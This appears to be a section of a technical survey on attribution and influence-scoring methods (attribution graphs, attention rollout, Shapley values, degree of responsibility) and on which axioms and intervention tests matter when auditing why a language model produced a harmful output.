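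A feature can have a low influence score and still decide the model's answer. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before producing "accountant". They measured how much of the influence between prompt and output passed through features for the planned word. The share was small even when the model correctly chose "an". Yet setting those features to zero made "an" less likely, and it hardly affected prompts where the answer was "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the influence passes through features that promote both "a" and "an". These features get high scores even though they don't help the model choose between the two.

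### Absolute values hide cancellation

In the worked network, input a never affects y, but it has the highest influence score. The result depends on how the analyst treats negative edges:

| Treatment of negative edges | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Set to zero | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Keep the sign and divide by the signed total | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| True effect of setting the input to 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

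Keeping the signs turns the score into a form of relevance propagation and gives the right proportions here, but it can be unstable. If a node received 4 from one source and −3.9 from another, the signed total would be 0.1 and the shares would be 40 and −39. Taking absolute values avoids this because every share then lies between 0 and 1.

Ablating features would not reveal the mistake. Removing h1, h2 or h3 changes y by 4, 2 or 1 in absolute value, which ranks the features in the same order as their influence scores. The rank correlation for these three nodes would be perfect, even though the ranking of the inputs is wrong. Ameisen et al. and Mazur et al. ablated features rather than prompt words, so their correlations don't show that the scores rank tokens correctly.

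Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, name non-transitivity as a pitfall of testing a graph one edge at a time. For example, a affects h1 and h1 affects y, but a does not affect y. They test whole paths instead, but this doesn't solve an auditor's problem either. In the same example, removing only the path from a through h1 lowers y from 3 to 1 because the opposing path through h2 remains, even though a has no overall effect on y.

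Opposing influences occur in trained models. In the graph for a feature that represents cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They tried to turn dogs into cats in 36 images per condition. Reversing the text feature alone produced no cats, and suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in one image. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of the images, but they suppressed the dog features less strongly in this combined test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text feature. An unsigned score would list the text feature among the influences on the cat feature without showing that it suppresses the cat feature. Auditors should therefore check the signs of the original edges before describing a node as a cause.

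Cancellation can also make an influence disappear. To make the graph readable, Mazur and colleagues merge the nodes for the same feature at different positions and sum their signed edges. If a feature contributes 5 at one position and −5 at another, the merged edge and the feature's influence along it are both zero. Before merging, the two contributions would have counted as 10.

### Normalisation discards scale

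After step 2, the edges into every node sum to 1, however strong its total input was. This is PageRank's Edge Multiplication axiom with the edges reversed. A score of 0.3 is therefore 30% of an unknown quantity, so auditors cannot use it to compare the strength of an influence in two graphs.

Influence scores use the same scale from 0 to 1 even when the inputs being explained differ greatly in size. In Mazur and colleagues' FLUX.1[schnell] graphs, the input to be explained had a median size of 50.5 for image features. In 45 of the 80 graphs for SD3.5-medium, the input's size was below 2. An auditor therefore needs the original totals as well as the scores.

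Scale also matters inside a single graph, because part of a feature's input may be constant. Mazur and colleagues leave constants such as biases out of their graphs. Suppose a feature computes h = 0.9 + 0.1·x and x is 1. The only edge into h comes from x, so x gets all the credit for h, although removing x would lower h by only 10%.

A source's share can also greatly understate its influence. The features in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder output zero unless their total input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and a feature receives 9.5 from one source and 1 from another, the weaker source has a share of less than 10%, yet removing it would switch the feature off.

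### Why long paths get too much weight

The scores of all the nodes behind an output sum to the average number of edges on a walk, because each walk passes through one such node per edge. Suppose an output gets half its input directly from token 1 and the other half from token 2, through a chain of six features. Both tokens and all six features score ½. The tokens correctly tie, but the seven nodes on token 2's route hold seven eighths of the total score. An auditor who adds up the scores of related features, or prunes by cumulative score, will therefore favour the longer route.

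The length of a path depends partly on how the analyst constructs the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. The per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

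A simple count of paths can be misleading. A residual network with n modules has 2ⁿ paths, since a path can go through or skip each module. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied an image classifier with 54 modules, where more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 of them. They sampled paths of each length and found that the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. When they multiplied this gradient by the number of paths of each length, almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

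Veit and colleagues then trained a new network using mainly paths of these lengths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the long paths were not needed for training. But they summed the sizes of the gradients and ignored their signs, so their totals don't show how much the paths cancel each other out.

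Attention rollout with the half-and-half mix has this problem in full, because it gives every pattern of using and skipping attention layers the same weight. An attribution graph does better because its edges reflect measured effects, but normalisation can still give a long path a large share when its effect is small. For example, in a chain of six features where each equals half the previous value plus a constant ½, a starting input of 1 gives every feature a value of 1. If the graph leaves out the constants, normalisation gives each edge a share of 1, so the whole path also has a share of 1. Yet setting the input to 0 would lower the last feature by only 1/64.

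Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for a small part of the graph that could reproduce a language model's prediction. They worked backwards from the final vector, adding the most important available edge at each step, and then ran the model with only the selected edges. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges, mostly in early layers, were enough to recover the most likely token. About 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability. So most paths can be removed without changing the top prediction, although a small set of edges can still contain long paths.

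### When random walks match gradients

In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) relate influence in graph neural networks to random walks. Each layer of these networks gives a node a new vector computed from the average of its own vector and its neighbours'. The paper measures one node's influence on another by the size of a derivative, which is how much the second node's final vector changes when the first node's starting vector changes slightly. It proves that, in expectation, each node's share of the influence on a given node equals the probability that a random walk starting at the given node ends there. The proof assumes that every path through the network's ReLU neurons is active with the same probability ρ, which may limit how far the theorem justifies scores based on random walks.

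The proof has three steps:

1. Write the derivative as a sum over paths. Each term is the product of the averaging weights, the network's trained weights, and a factor that is 1 if the path is active and 0 if a ReLU blocks it.
2. Take the expectation, which replaces the last factor with ρ for every path.
3. Convert the results to shares. The trained weights have the same total effect for every starting node, so they cancel along with ρ. Only the averaging weights remain, and their product along a path is the probability that a random walk follows it.

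None of these results holds for a single decision, where each path is either active or blocked and ρ is irrelevant. Suppose that inputs u and v have one path each, and that each path is independently active half the time. The random walk gives u and v equal shares, but both paths are active in only a quarter of decisions. In half of all decisions, one input has all the influence, and in the remaining quarter neither has any.

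Positive and negative influences can also cancel in the expectation over inputs. If a derivative is 2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the rest, its average is 0, although the influence is strong on every input.

The third step also fails for transformers. In Xu and colleagues' networks, every node in a layer uses the same trained weights, so those weights cancel. In a transformer, different attention heads apply different weights, so paths through different heads have no common factor to cancel.

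Xu and colleagues found that heat maps of influence in trained networks looked similar to random walks on a network of scientific citations. The theorem and the heat maps help explain how far information tends to spread in this kind of network, but an auditor investigating why a model gave one harmful answer needs the derivatives for that answer.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention can give a score of zero to an input that matters, which is the opposite of the error from hidden cancellation. Suppose the output is y = p × v, where v is the value at one token and p, the attention weight on that token, depends on another token, q. With p frozen, the graph has an edge from v to y but none from q, so q scores zero even if changing it would reduce p, and therefore y, almost to zero.

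Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The model probably did so because the word before "Sally", "Aunt", is also the last word of the prompt.

The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The model answers "B", for 1945, and the graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". This leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation revealed three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they were important. Ameisen and colleagues say the rest of their explanation involves significant conjecture.

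Frozen attention reportedly makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. A jailbreak could be one such case if it works by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful part of a request. The graph would then show the influence of the parts the model attended to, but not why it attended less to the harmful part.

Attributing the attention weights themselves is possible in principle. Before conversion to shares, the attention score between two positions is the product of two vectors, a query from the position that attends and a key from the position it attends to. If each vector is a sum of feature contributions, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

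score = sum over query features i and key features j of (contribution of i) · (contribution of j)

In the first example, one large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues propose this approach but warn that it can produce many pairs. With about 100 active features at each position, there are about 10,000 pairs for every two positions in every head. Several heads may also contribute to the same effect. A single score doesn't determine an attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

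Two of the 2026 studies described above still freeze attention. Hanna and Ameisen state that their edges are exact only for the given attention patterns and rescaling factors, and Mazur and colleagues leave explaining attention patterns to future work.

### Errors and inactive features

A walk that reaches an error node stops there, so the source of its influence is unknown. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence reaches the tokens and 39% ends at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% reaches the tokens. An auditor who drops the error nodes and rescales the token scores to sum to 1 assumes that the missing influence came from the tokens in the same proportions as the rest.

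Unusual prompts are likely to make the errors worse, because a transcoder learns from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features. Attackers often disguise their requests this way, so the graph may be least complete for the prompts an auditor most needs to understand.

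The size of the errors also depends on the target. In FLUX.1[schnell], Mazur and colleagues found that error nodes supplied 30% of the input to be explained when the target was an image feature, but only 3.5% when it was a text feature. These figures include contributions from features that they left unexplored to save computation.

By default, the graph has no nodes for inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact, Ameisen and colleagues would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out. The same problem arises if the model gives a harmful answer because its refusal features stayed inactive.

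Comparing two similar prompts can help find the missing features. Ameisen and colleagues paired a question about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active in at least one of them. An auditor could do the same with a harmful request that the model answered and a close variant that it refused. Mazur and colleagues' method can then take an inactive feature as its target, because it explains the feature's total input before the threshold is applied. The auditor would need the signed edges to see what kept the refusal feature below its threshold.

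## Which axioms an audit of a harmful output needs

An auditor can ask several questions about a harmful output, and a score that helps with one can mislead on another. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,396 questions about the actions of AI agents, including which policy an action rested on, where a value in a command came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. The same agent's record can need a different explanation for each of these questions.

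According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and when two methods disagree it is usually ill-posed to ask which one is correct. That is a fair description of dividing credit, which no experiment can settle. But an experiment can settle whether the model would have given the same answer without a certain passage. The auditor should therefore pick the question first:

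| Audit question | What the score has to do | Axioms that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Would the answer have occurred without this passage? | Match the effect of removing it | Null input |
| How is credit divided among passages that were each sufficient? | Account for the whole effect | Completeness, symmetry |
| Would an equivalent model get the same explanation? | Depend only on inputs and outputs | Implementation invariance |
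| Did a passage push towards the harm or against it? | Show a direction | Sign, linearity |
| Which internal part should the developer repair? | Predict the effect of changing that part | Agreement with interventions |

### Would the answer have occurred without this passage?

In this audit, a passage's score has to match what happens when the auditor removes that passage and runs the model again. The scores don't have to sum to a fixed total. Suppose a model complies only when a prompt contains both a harmful request and a claim of authority. Removing either one prevents the harm, so each has an effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2 for one harmful answer. The Shapley value, which satisfies completeness, gives each 1/2. An auditor could wrongly conclude that deleting the claim would have only halved the harm.

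*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and shows that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. The main argument for keeping completeness is that it exposes omissions. When some of the influence in an attribution graph ends at error nodes, an auditor who sees only the token scores can't tell that anything is missing without knowing what the scores should add up to.

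The null input axiom matters more for this question, because an auditor who blames a passage that has no effect on the output will recommend a useless fix. In the worked network, Katz centrality without signs ranks input a first even though a doesn't affect the output.

Random sampling complicates the axiom that a passage the model ignores should score zero, since outputs can differ by chance between runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) restores the Shapley axioms by storing the model's output for each combination of inputs and reusing it. But the axioms then hold only for the stored outputs, so an ignored passage can still get a nonzero score if two of those outputs differed by chance.

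One argument against the null input axiom is that it can hide indirect discrimination. A model that ignores an applicant's sex but uses their occupation may still discriminate by sex, yet the axiom would give sex a score of zero. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value, but it had the largest score of any feature when they also credited it with what it revealed about marital status, occupation and working hours.

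### Several passages, each of them sufficient

Leave-one-out gives interchangeable passages no credit, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally among them, as the earlier example of two sufficient sentences showed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same contrast for three agents that give identical answers. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that leave-one-out also gives no credit to interchangeable passages in a model's context.

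Completeness and symmetry together produce the equal split, but an equal split doesn't show that the passages were interchangeable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point about two duplicate AI models, which each have a Shapley value of 1/2. Two passages that are both necessary also get 1/2 each, so an auditor who sees only Shapley values can't tell whether deleting one passage would have prevented the harm or changed nothing.

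The degree of responsibility separates these cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define it as

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. (Those changes must not prevent the outcome by themselves.) Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and scores 1.

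For two passages A and B in a prompt that produced a harmful answer, the scores of A are:

| What the harmful answer required | Effect of removing A | Shapley value of A | Responsibility of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both A and B | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A has a responsibility of 1/2, preventing the harm by changing A would require one other change. A responsibility of 1/3 would mean two other changes. These scores sum to 11/6 in the first election and to 6 in the second, so they violate completeness and are not shares of the credit.

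Later work defines causes differently but keeps this result. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's 2015 definition, which lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. When two passages are each sufficient for the output, neither is a cause alone, but the pair is. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) scores each variable in a cause as 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and variables held fixed. The pair has two variables and nothing needs to be held fixed, so each passage again scores 1/2.

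An auditor can use this score without access to the model's internals, as *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out for classifiers. But the score needs a yes-or-no outcome, and finding the smallest set of changes can mean searching many combinations. The score also isn't a moral verdict, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions.

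They propose a separate degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Degree of blame is closer than responsibility to the question of whether a developer should have foreseen the harm.

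### When one cause produces another

Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is wrong when one input determines another. If the second always follows from the first, both carry the same information about the output, and a Shapley value based on realistic data gives them equal credit. An analyst might prefer to credit the one that came first in the causal chain. Their asymmetric Shapley value replaces the plain average over all orders with a weighted one:

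φᵢ = sum over all orders of w(order) × [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here P is the set of players who come before i, and the weights w sum to 1. Efficiency, additivity and null player still hold for any such weights. To credit root causes, the analyst gives weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects. Giving weight only to orders in which effects come first credits immediate causes.

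In language models this issue arises with text that the model writes for itself. Suppose an agent reads a forum post, which leads it to write a plan, and the plan leads to a harmful answer. The agent writes the plan if and only if it reads the post, and the answer is harmful if and only if the plan is there. The methods divide the credit as follows:

| Method | Forum post | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with missing text replaced by a fixed baseline | 0 | 1 |
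| Asymmetric Shapley value, causes first | 1 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley Flow | 1, on the edge from post to plan | 1, on the edge from plan to answer |

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the causal Shapley value, which keeps symmetry but changes the payoff function. With the new function, setting the post to "present" also produces the plan, so the post gets credit for its indirect effect. The method then averages over both orders as usual.

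Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change when an analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. They use a network whose output is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Knowing one bit leaves the expected output at 1/2. When the true output is 1, knowing both bits raises the expected output to 1, so the symmetric values are 1/4 each. If the analyst declares that the first bit precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although the data and the network have not changed.

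This objection applies to prompts too. If a harmful answer requires two unrelated passages, ordering them by their position on the page gives all the credit to the later one. An auditor should therefore impose an order only where one text influenced another. For an agent's plan, the auditor can test this by removing the post. In ordinary datasets, people usually have to supply the causal order, as the package *shapr* (2025) requires for both kinds of value.

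Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) criticise both approaches in *Shapley Flow*. Asymmetric values can give an immediate cause no credit even though changing it would change the output. Causal Shapley values make a cause look weaker when the analyst includes more of its effects. In the example above, splitting the plan into two successive steps lowers the post's score from 1/2 to 1/3.

Shapley Flow gives credit to edges instead. Its distinctive axiom, boundary consistency, requires an edge to have the same score for every cut that crosses it, where a cut separates the sources in the causal graph from the output. The scores of the edges crossing any one cut must also sum to the total change in output. Together with versions of the linearity and dummy axioms, these requirements allow only one method. It suits an auditor who wants to know where a harm started and how it reached the output, but it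 requires a complete causal graph.

I don't expect any single weighting to settle the dispute. Heskes and colleagues themselves say that the better explanation of a causal chain may depend on the context.

### Equivalent models and the route a decision took

Implementation invariance prevents a developer from changing an explanation by rewriting a network in a way that keeps all its outputs the same. It also allows a fair comparison between two vendors' models that behave identically. But some auditors need to know which route through the network produced a decision, and this axiom rules out any score that depends on the route.

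Chockler and Halpern illustrate the conflict with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Either rock would shatter it, but Suzy's arrives first. In a causal model with only the two throws and the bottle, each throw has a responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model that also records whether each rock hits, Billy's throw has a responsibility of 0 and Suzy's has 1, or 1/2 if the analyst excludes the case where Billy's accurate throw misses for no reason. The bottle shatters in both models exactly when at least one person throws, so the models compute the same function but assign different responsibility.

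*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a case closer to an audit. A bank runs credit checks only on men, and it refuses Alice a loan. Changing only her gender or only her credit record would not get her the loan under the bank's overall rule, so leave-one-out assigns influence to neither, and an even split assigns it to both. But the bank never checked her credit, so her gender alone produced the refusal. A bank that checked everyone's credit first could make the same decisions for a different reason. A discrimination audit may need to distinguish these banks, but a score with implementation invariance would be the same for both.

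### Towards the harm or against it

If an influence measure has no signs, an auditor could mistake a safety warning for a cause of the harm it was meant to prevent, and recommend deleting it. But a single sign may not describe a passage whose effect depends on context. Suppose that a user's claim to be a novelist raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1 to 0.4 on its own, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 when the prompt also contains a jailbreak. The claim's Shapley value is the average of +0.3 and −0.2, or +0.05, even though the claim made a harmful answer less likely in the prompt the user sent, which included the jailbreak.

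*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes the same pattern in image classifiers, where a feature can support a label when few other features are visible but count against it in the full image. It proposes the least core, which considers every coalition without fixed weights for coalition size. With only two players, the least core equals the Shapley value, so the claim would still score +0.05. The auditor should report the two effects separately.

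The choice of payoff function can also reverse the sign of a feature's score. Wang and colleagues explained a model's mortality prediction for a 40-year-old, compared with a 35-year-old. Age scored +0.1 with a fixed baseline but −0.26 when the method filled in missing values from realistic data. The person's magnesium level suggested someone older than 40, so revealing the true age lowered the prediction. An auditor could have concluded from the negative score that being older protected this person.

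Even a correct sign describes only the change from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues study the family of models ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and show that the sign of a complete and linear score can disagree with the direction of a small change in at least a quarter of them.

Linearity matters when the target is a difference between two logits. In the earlier example, "Write" added 3 to the logits of both "Okay" and "Sorry", so a linear method gives it a score of 0 for the difference. Adding up absolute values gives "Write" 6, "bomb" 5 and "detailed" 2, which ranks "Write" first even though it has no effect on the choice. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* keeps linearity as a reasonable requirement for any method. But linearity does not constrain the scores for targets that are not weighted sums, such as the higher of two judges' harm scores, and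 the degree of responsibility cannot satisfy it because its outcomes are yes or no.

### Choosing a part to repair

A developer who wants to repair a model needs scores that predict what a repair will do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accordingly defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the states those interventions create. The family matters because different interventions on the same variable can have different effects. For example, if y = min(1, u) and u = 1, setting u to 0 lowers y by 1, but doubling u leaves y unchanged.

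Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, propose five postulates for the strength of arrows in a causal graph:

- Causal Markov condition: if a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still be consistent with how the variables depend on one another.
- Mutual information: if the whole graph is X → Y, the arrow's strength is the mutual information between X and Y, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
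- Locality: the strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- Quantitative Markov condition: the strength of X → Y is at least the information that X gives about Y when Y's other direct causes are already known.
- Heredity: if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

Their own measure satisfies all five. It cuts the arrows in a set S, feeds each open end with random values drawn from the usual distribution of the variable that used to supply it, and compares the resulting distribution P_S with the original P:

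strength of S = D(P ‖ P_S)

D is the relative entropy, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins, X and Z, shows heads. Setting X to heads or tails does not change the average of Y, so a measure based on averages would give the arrow from X a strength of zero. Measured by D, the arrow's strength is 1 bit, because cutting it makes Y unpredictable from the coins.

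This measure is poorly suited to auditing one answer. On a single prompt every variable has only one value, so cutting an arrow changes nothing and every strength is zero. The auditor has to choose a population of prompts, and the result describes the model's usual behaviour across those prompts.

An arrow can also be strong without affecting the harmful output. In the worked network, cutting either edge out of input a changes y by 2, but cutting both leaves y unchanged. If strength meant the effect on y alone, the pair would have zero strength while each edge had a nonzero strength, which would violate heredity. Janzing and colleagues' measure compares all the variables, including h1 and h2, so it gives the pair a nonzero strength when a varies, even though cutting both edges doesn't change y.

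*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) objects that a measure can satisfy all five postulates and still fail to attribute contributions, because it doesn't distinguish information a node generated from information it inherited. If a feature only copies a passage and the answer copies the feature, both arrows have full strength. These strengths are acceptable for repair, since cutting either arrow would work, but they don't identify the source. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing each measure with a clear causal question.

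PageRank's edge multiplication axiom is a poor fit for repair because it discards scale. Dividing by totals makes sources easy to compare within one node, but if a developer repaired a model by halving every weight into a feature that promotes harmful answers, an auditor who compared shares would find no change.

Wąs and Skibski's locality axiom, which differs from the postulate of the same name, requires that adding a disconnected graph not change existing scores. It is hard to object to, but it rarely constrains the analysis of a single prompt, where almost everything is connected. It matters when an auditor pools cases. For example, if a passage has a score of 0.4 and the auditor rescales the scores of two unrelated conversations to sum to 1 together, the passage's score may fall to 0.2, below a reporting threshold of 0.3.

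### Why anonymity allows a bias towards early tokens

Anonymity requires that renaming the nodes not change their scores, and Chen and colleagues include it among the axioms that every desirable influence-based centrality should satisfy. Attention rollout satisfies it. If a matrix P reorders the names, each attention matrix A becomes PAPᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the inner factors cancel when we multiply the layers:

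(P·A(L)·Pᵀ) · … · (P·A(1)·Pᵀ) = P · A(L) · … · A(1) · Pᵀ

Each score therefore moves with its token. Yet rollout still favoured the first token heavily in the earlier example with uniform attention.

The axiom requires two tokens to have equal scores only if swapping their names leaves the graph unchanged. Under a causal mask, a swap always changes the graph, because the first position can send information to every later position while the last can send it only to itself. Moving a word from the end of the prompt to the start is not a renaming, because it changes the word's edges.

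An auditor needs symmetry of the model's function to rule out an unjustified position bias in the scores. Suppose the same instruction appears at the start and end of a prompt, either copy alone is enough to produce the output, and swapping the contents of the two positions never changes it. Symmetry then requires the two copies to have equal scores, but rollout can give almost all of the score to the first. Real models often respond differently to early and late text, so the condition for symmetry may not hold exactly.

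Anonymity affects an audit that uses one joint maximum flow. In the worked network, such a flow can rank either a or b first. If the algorithm breaks ties by the order in which a program lists the nodes, renaming them can change the ranking. The argument against anonymity is that some labels carry meaning. For example, an auditor may want to treat a deployer's system prompt differently from a user's message. Under anonymity, the auditor would have to build that distinction into the units or the question.

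### The measures compared

In the table below, F means that an axiom holds for the model's function, G means that it holds only for the graph, and a dash means that it doesn't hold in general. A G for null input means that only inputs with no path to the output are guaranteed a score of zero. A G for completeness means that the scores sum to a fixed total, such as 1. A G for linearity means that the scores for a weighted mix of output nodes are the same mix of the nodes' separate scores. The sign axiom requires that scores can be negative and that, in a linear model, their signs match the direction of each input's effect. An F for locality means that adding an input the model ignores doesn't change any other score.

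In the first five rows, the output is deterministic and the baseline is fixed, at zero for gradient times input. The asymmetric Shapley value keeps the same causal order when the inputs are renamed, and the degree of responsibility uses only inputs and outputs as variables. Attention flow is computed as a separate maximum flow for each token. Edge multiplication applies to a node's incoming weights, before any normalization that makes them sum to 1.

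| Measure | Null input | Sign | Completeness | Symmetry | Linearity | Implementation invariance | Anonymity | Locality | Edge multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | F | F | – | F | F | F | F | F | – |
| Shapley value | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | – |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | F | F | F | – | F | F | F | F | – |
| Integrated gradients | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | – |
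| Gradient times input | F | F | – | F | F | F | F | F | – |
| Degree of responsibility | F | – | – | F | – | F | F | F | – |
| Attention rollout | G | – | G | G | G | – | G | G | G |
| Attention flow | G | – | – | G | – | – | G | G | G |
| Katz centrality, signs removed | G | – | – | G | G | – | G | G | – |
| Backward PageRank and attribution-graph scores | G | – | G | G | G | – | G | G | G |

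## Testing an attribution by intervention

An axiom describes a measure in general, so it can't show that the scores for one prompt are right. The graph may leave out an important route, the program may contain a mistake, or an approximation may be poor. An auditor can look for such errors by changing the prompt or the model, running the model again and comparing the result with what the scores predicted.

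### Removing the highest-scoring units

The simplest test removes the k units with the highest scores and measures how far the target falls. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this the top-k drop:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the top k units)

Removing any part of a prompt can make the exact answer less likely, so the drop means little by itself. The auditor should compare it with the drops from removing random sets with the same number of sentences and a similar length. Suppose a prompt has 20 sentences, and removing the three top-ranked ones causes a larger drop than removing any of 99 such random sets. A ranking unrelated to the model's behaviour would produce this result at most one time in a hundred.

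An attribution can pass this test even if its top three sentences are in the wrong order. It can also fail even if its scores are right, because removing one sentence has no effect when another is sufficient on its own.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that common removal metrics could not distinguish some advanced methods from random scores, partly because these metrics remove units cumulatively. They remove the highest-scoring 10% of an image, then the next 10% while the first is still missing, which mixes the effects of the two groups.

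The alternative, SaCo, removes each group separately and compares every pair. If the group with the higher score has at least as large an effect as the other, the difference between their scores is added to a total. Otherwise it is subtracted. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a number from −1 to 1. For example, suppose three groups score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05. Only the first and second groups are in the wrong order, so SaCo is (−0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.4. If two groups contain the same information, removing either one alone can have no effect, so it makes sense to use both kinds of removal.

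### Checking the sign

An auditor who blames a passage needs to know that it pushed towards the output. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the test takes the token with the largest score in absolute value and removes it. The score fails if it has the wrong sign:

violation if score × [p(full input) − p(input without the token)] < 0

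Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask. The table shows the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0):

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
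| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Attention is never negative, so its violations are cases where the most attended token lowered the model's confidence. The gradient's size helped even without its sign, presumably because it changed which token ranked first. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on one model and 23% on another, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a signed method gets the sign right. These models were small by current standards, and violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers.

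The standard removal metrics gave similar results whether or not violations were present, so the sign test is worth running separately. But the sign test checks only one token per input, so if the audit concerns a passage that ranks third, the auditor has to test that passage too.

### Changes that should and shouldn't move the scores

If a score reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the auditor replaces the trained weights with random ones. Wu and colleagues note that earlier researchers used this randomisation as a sanity check. The check is most useful for scores computed from a graph, because a score that measures the model's output will almost always change.

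Rollout could fail this test. When the weights that produce attention scores are small random numbers, attention is nearly uniform. In the earlier example with three tokens and 12 layers, uniform attention gave the first token a score of 94%. If rollout also gave the first token about 94% in the trained model, that score would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because scores drawn at random for each set of weights would also pass.

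The opposite test makes a change that shouldn't matter. The auditor inserts a neutral sentence, such as one about office opening hours, and first confirms that the target hardly moves. The new sentence should then score close to zero, and the others should keep their order. (If the scores must sum to 1, they may all shrink a little.)

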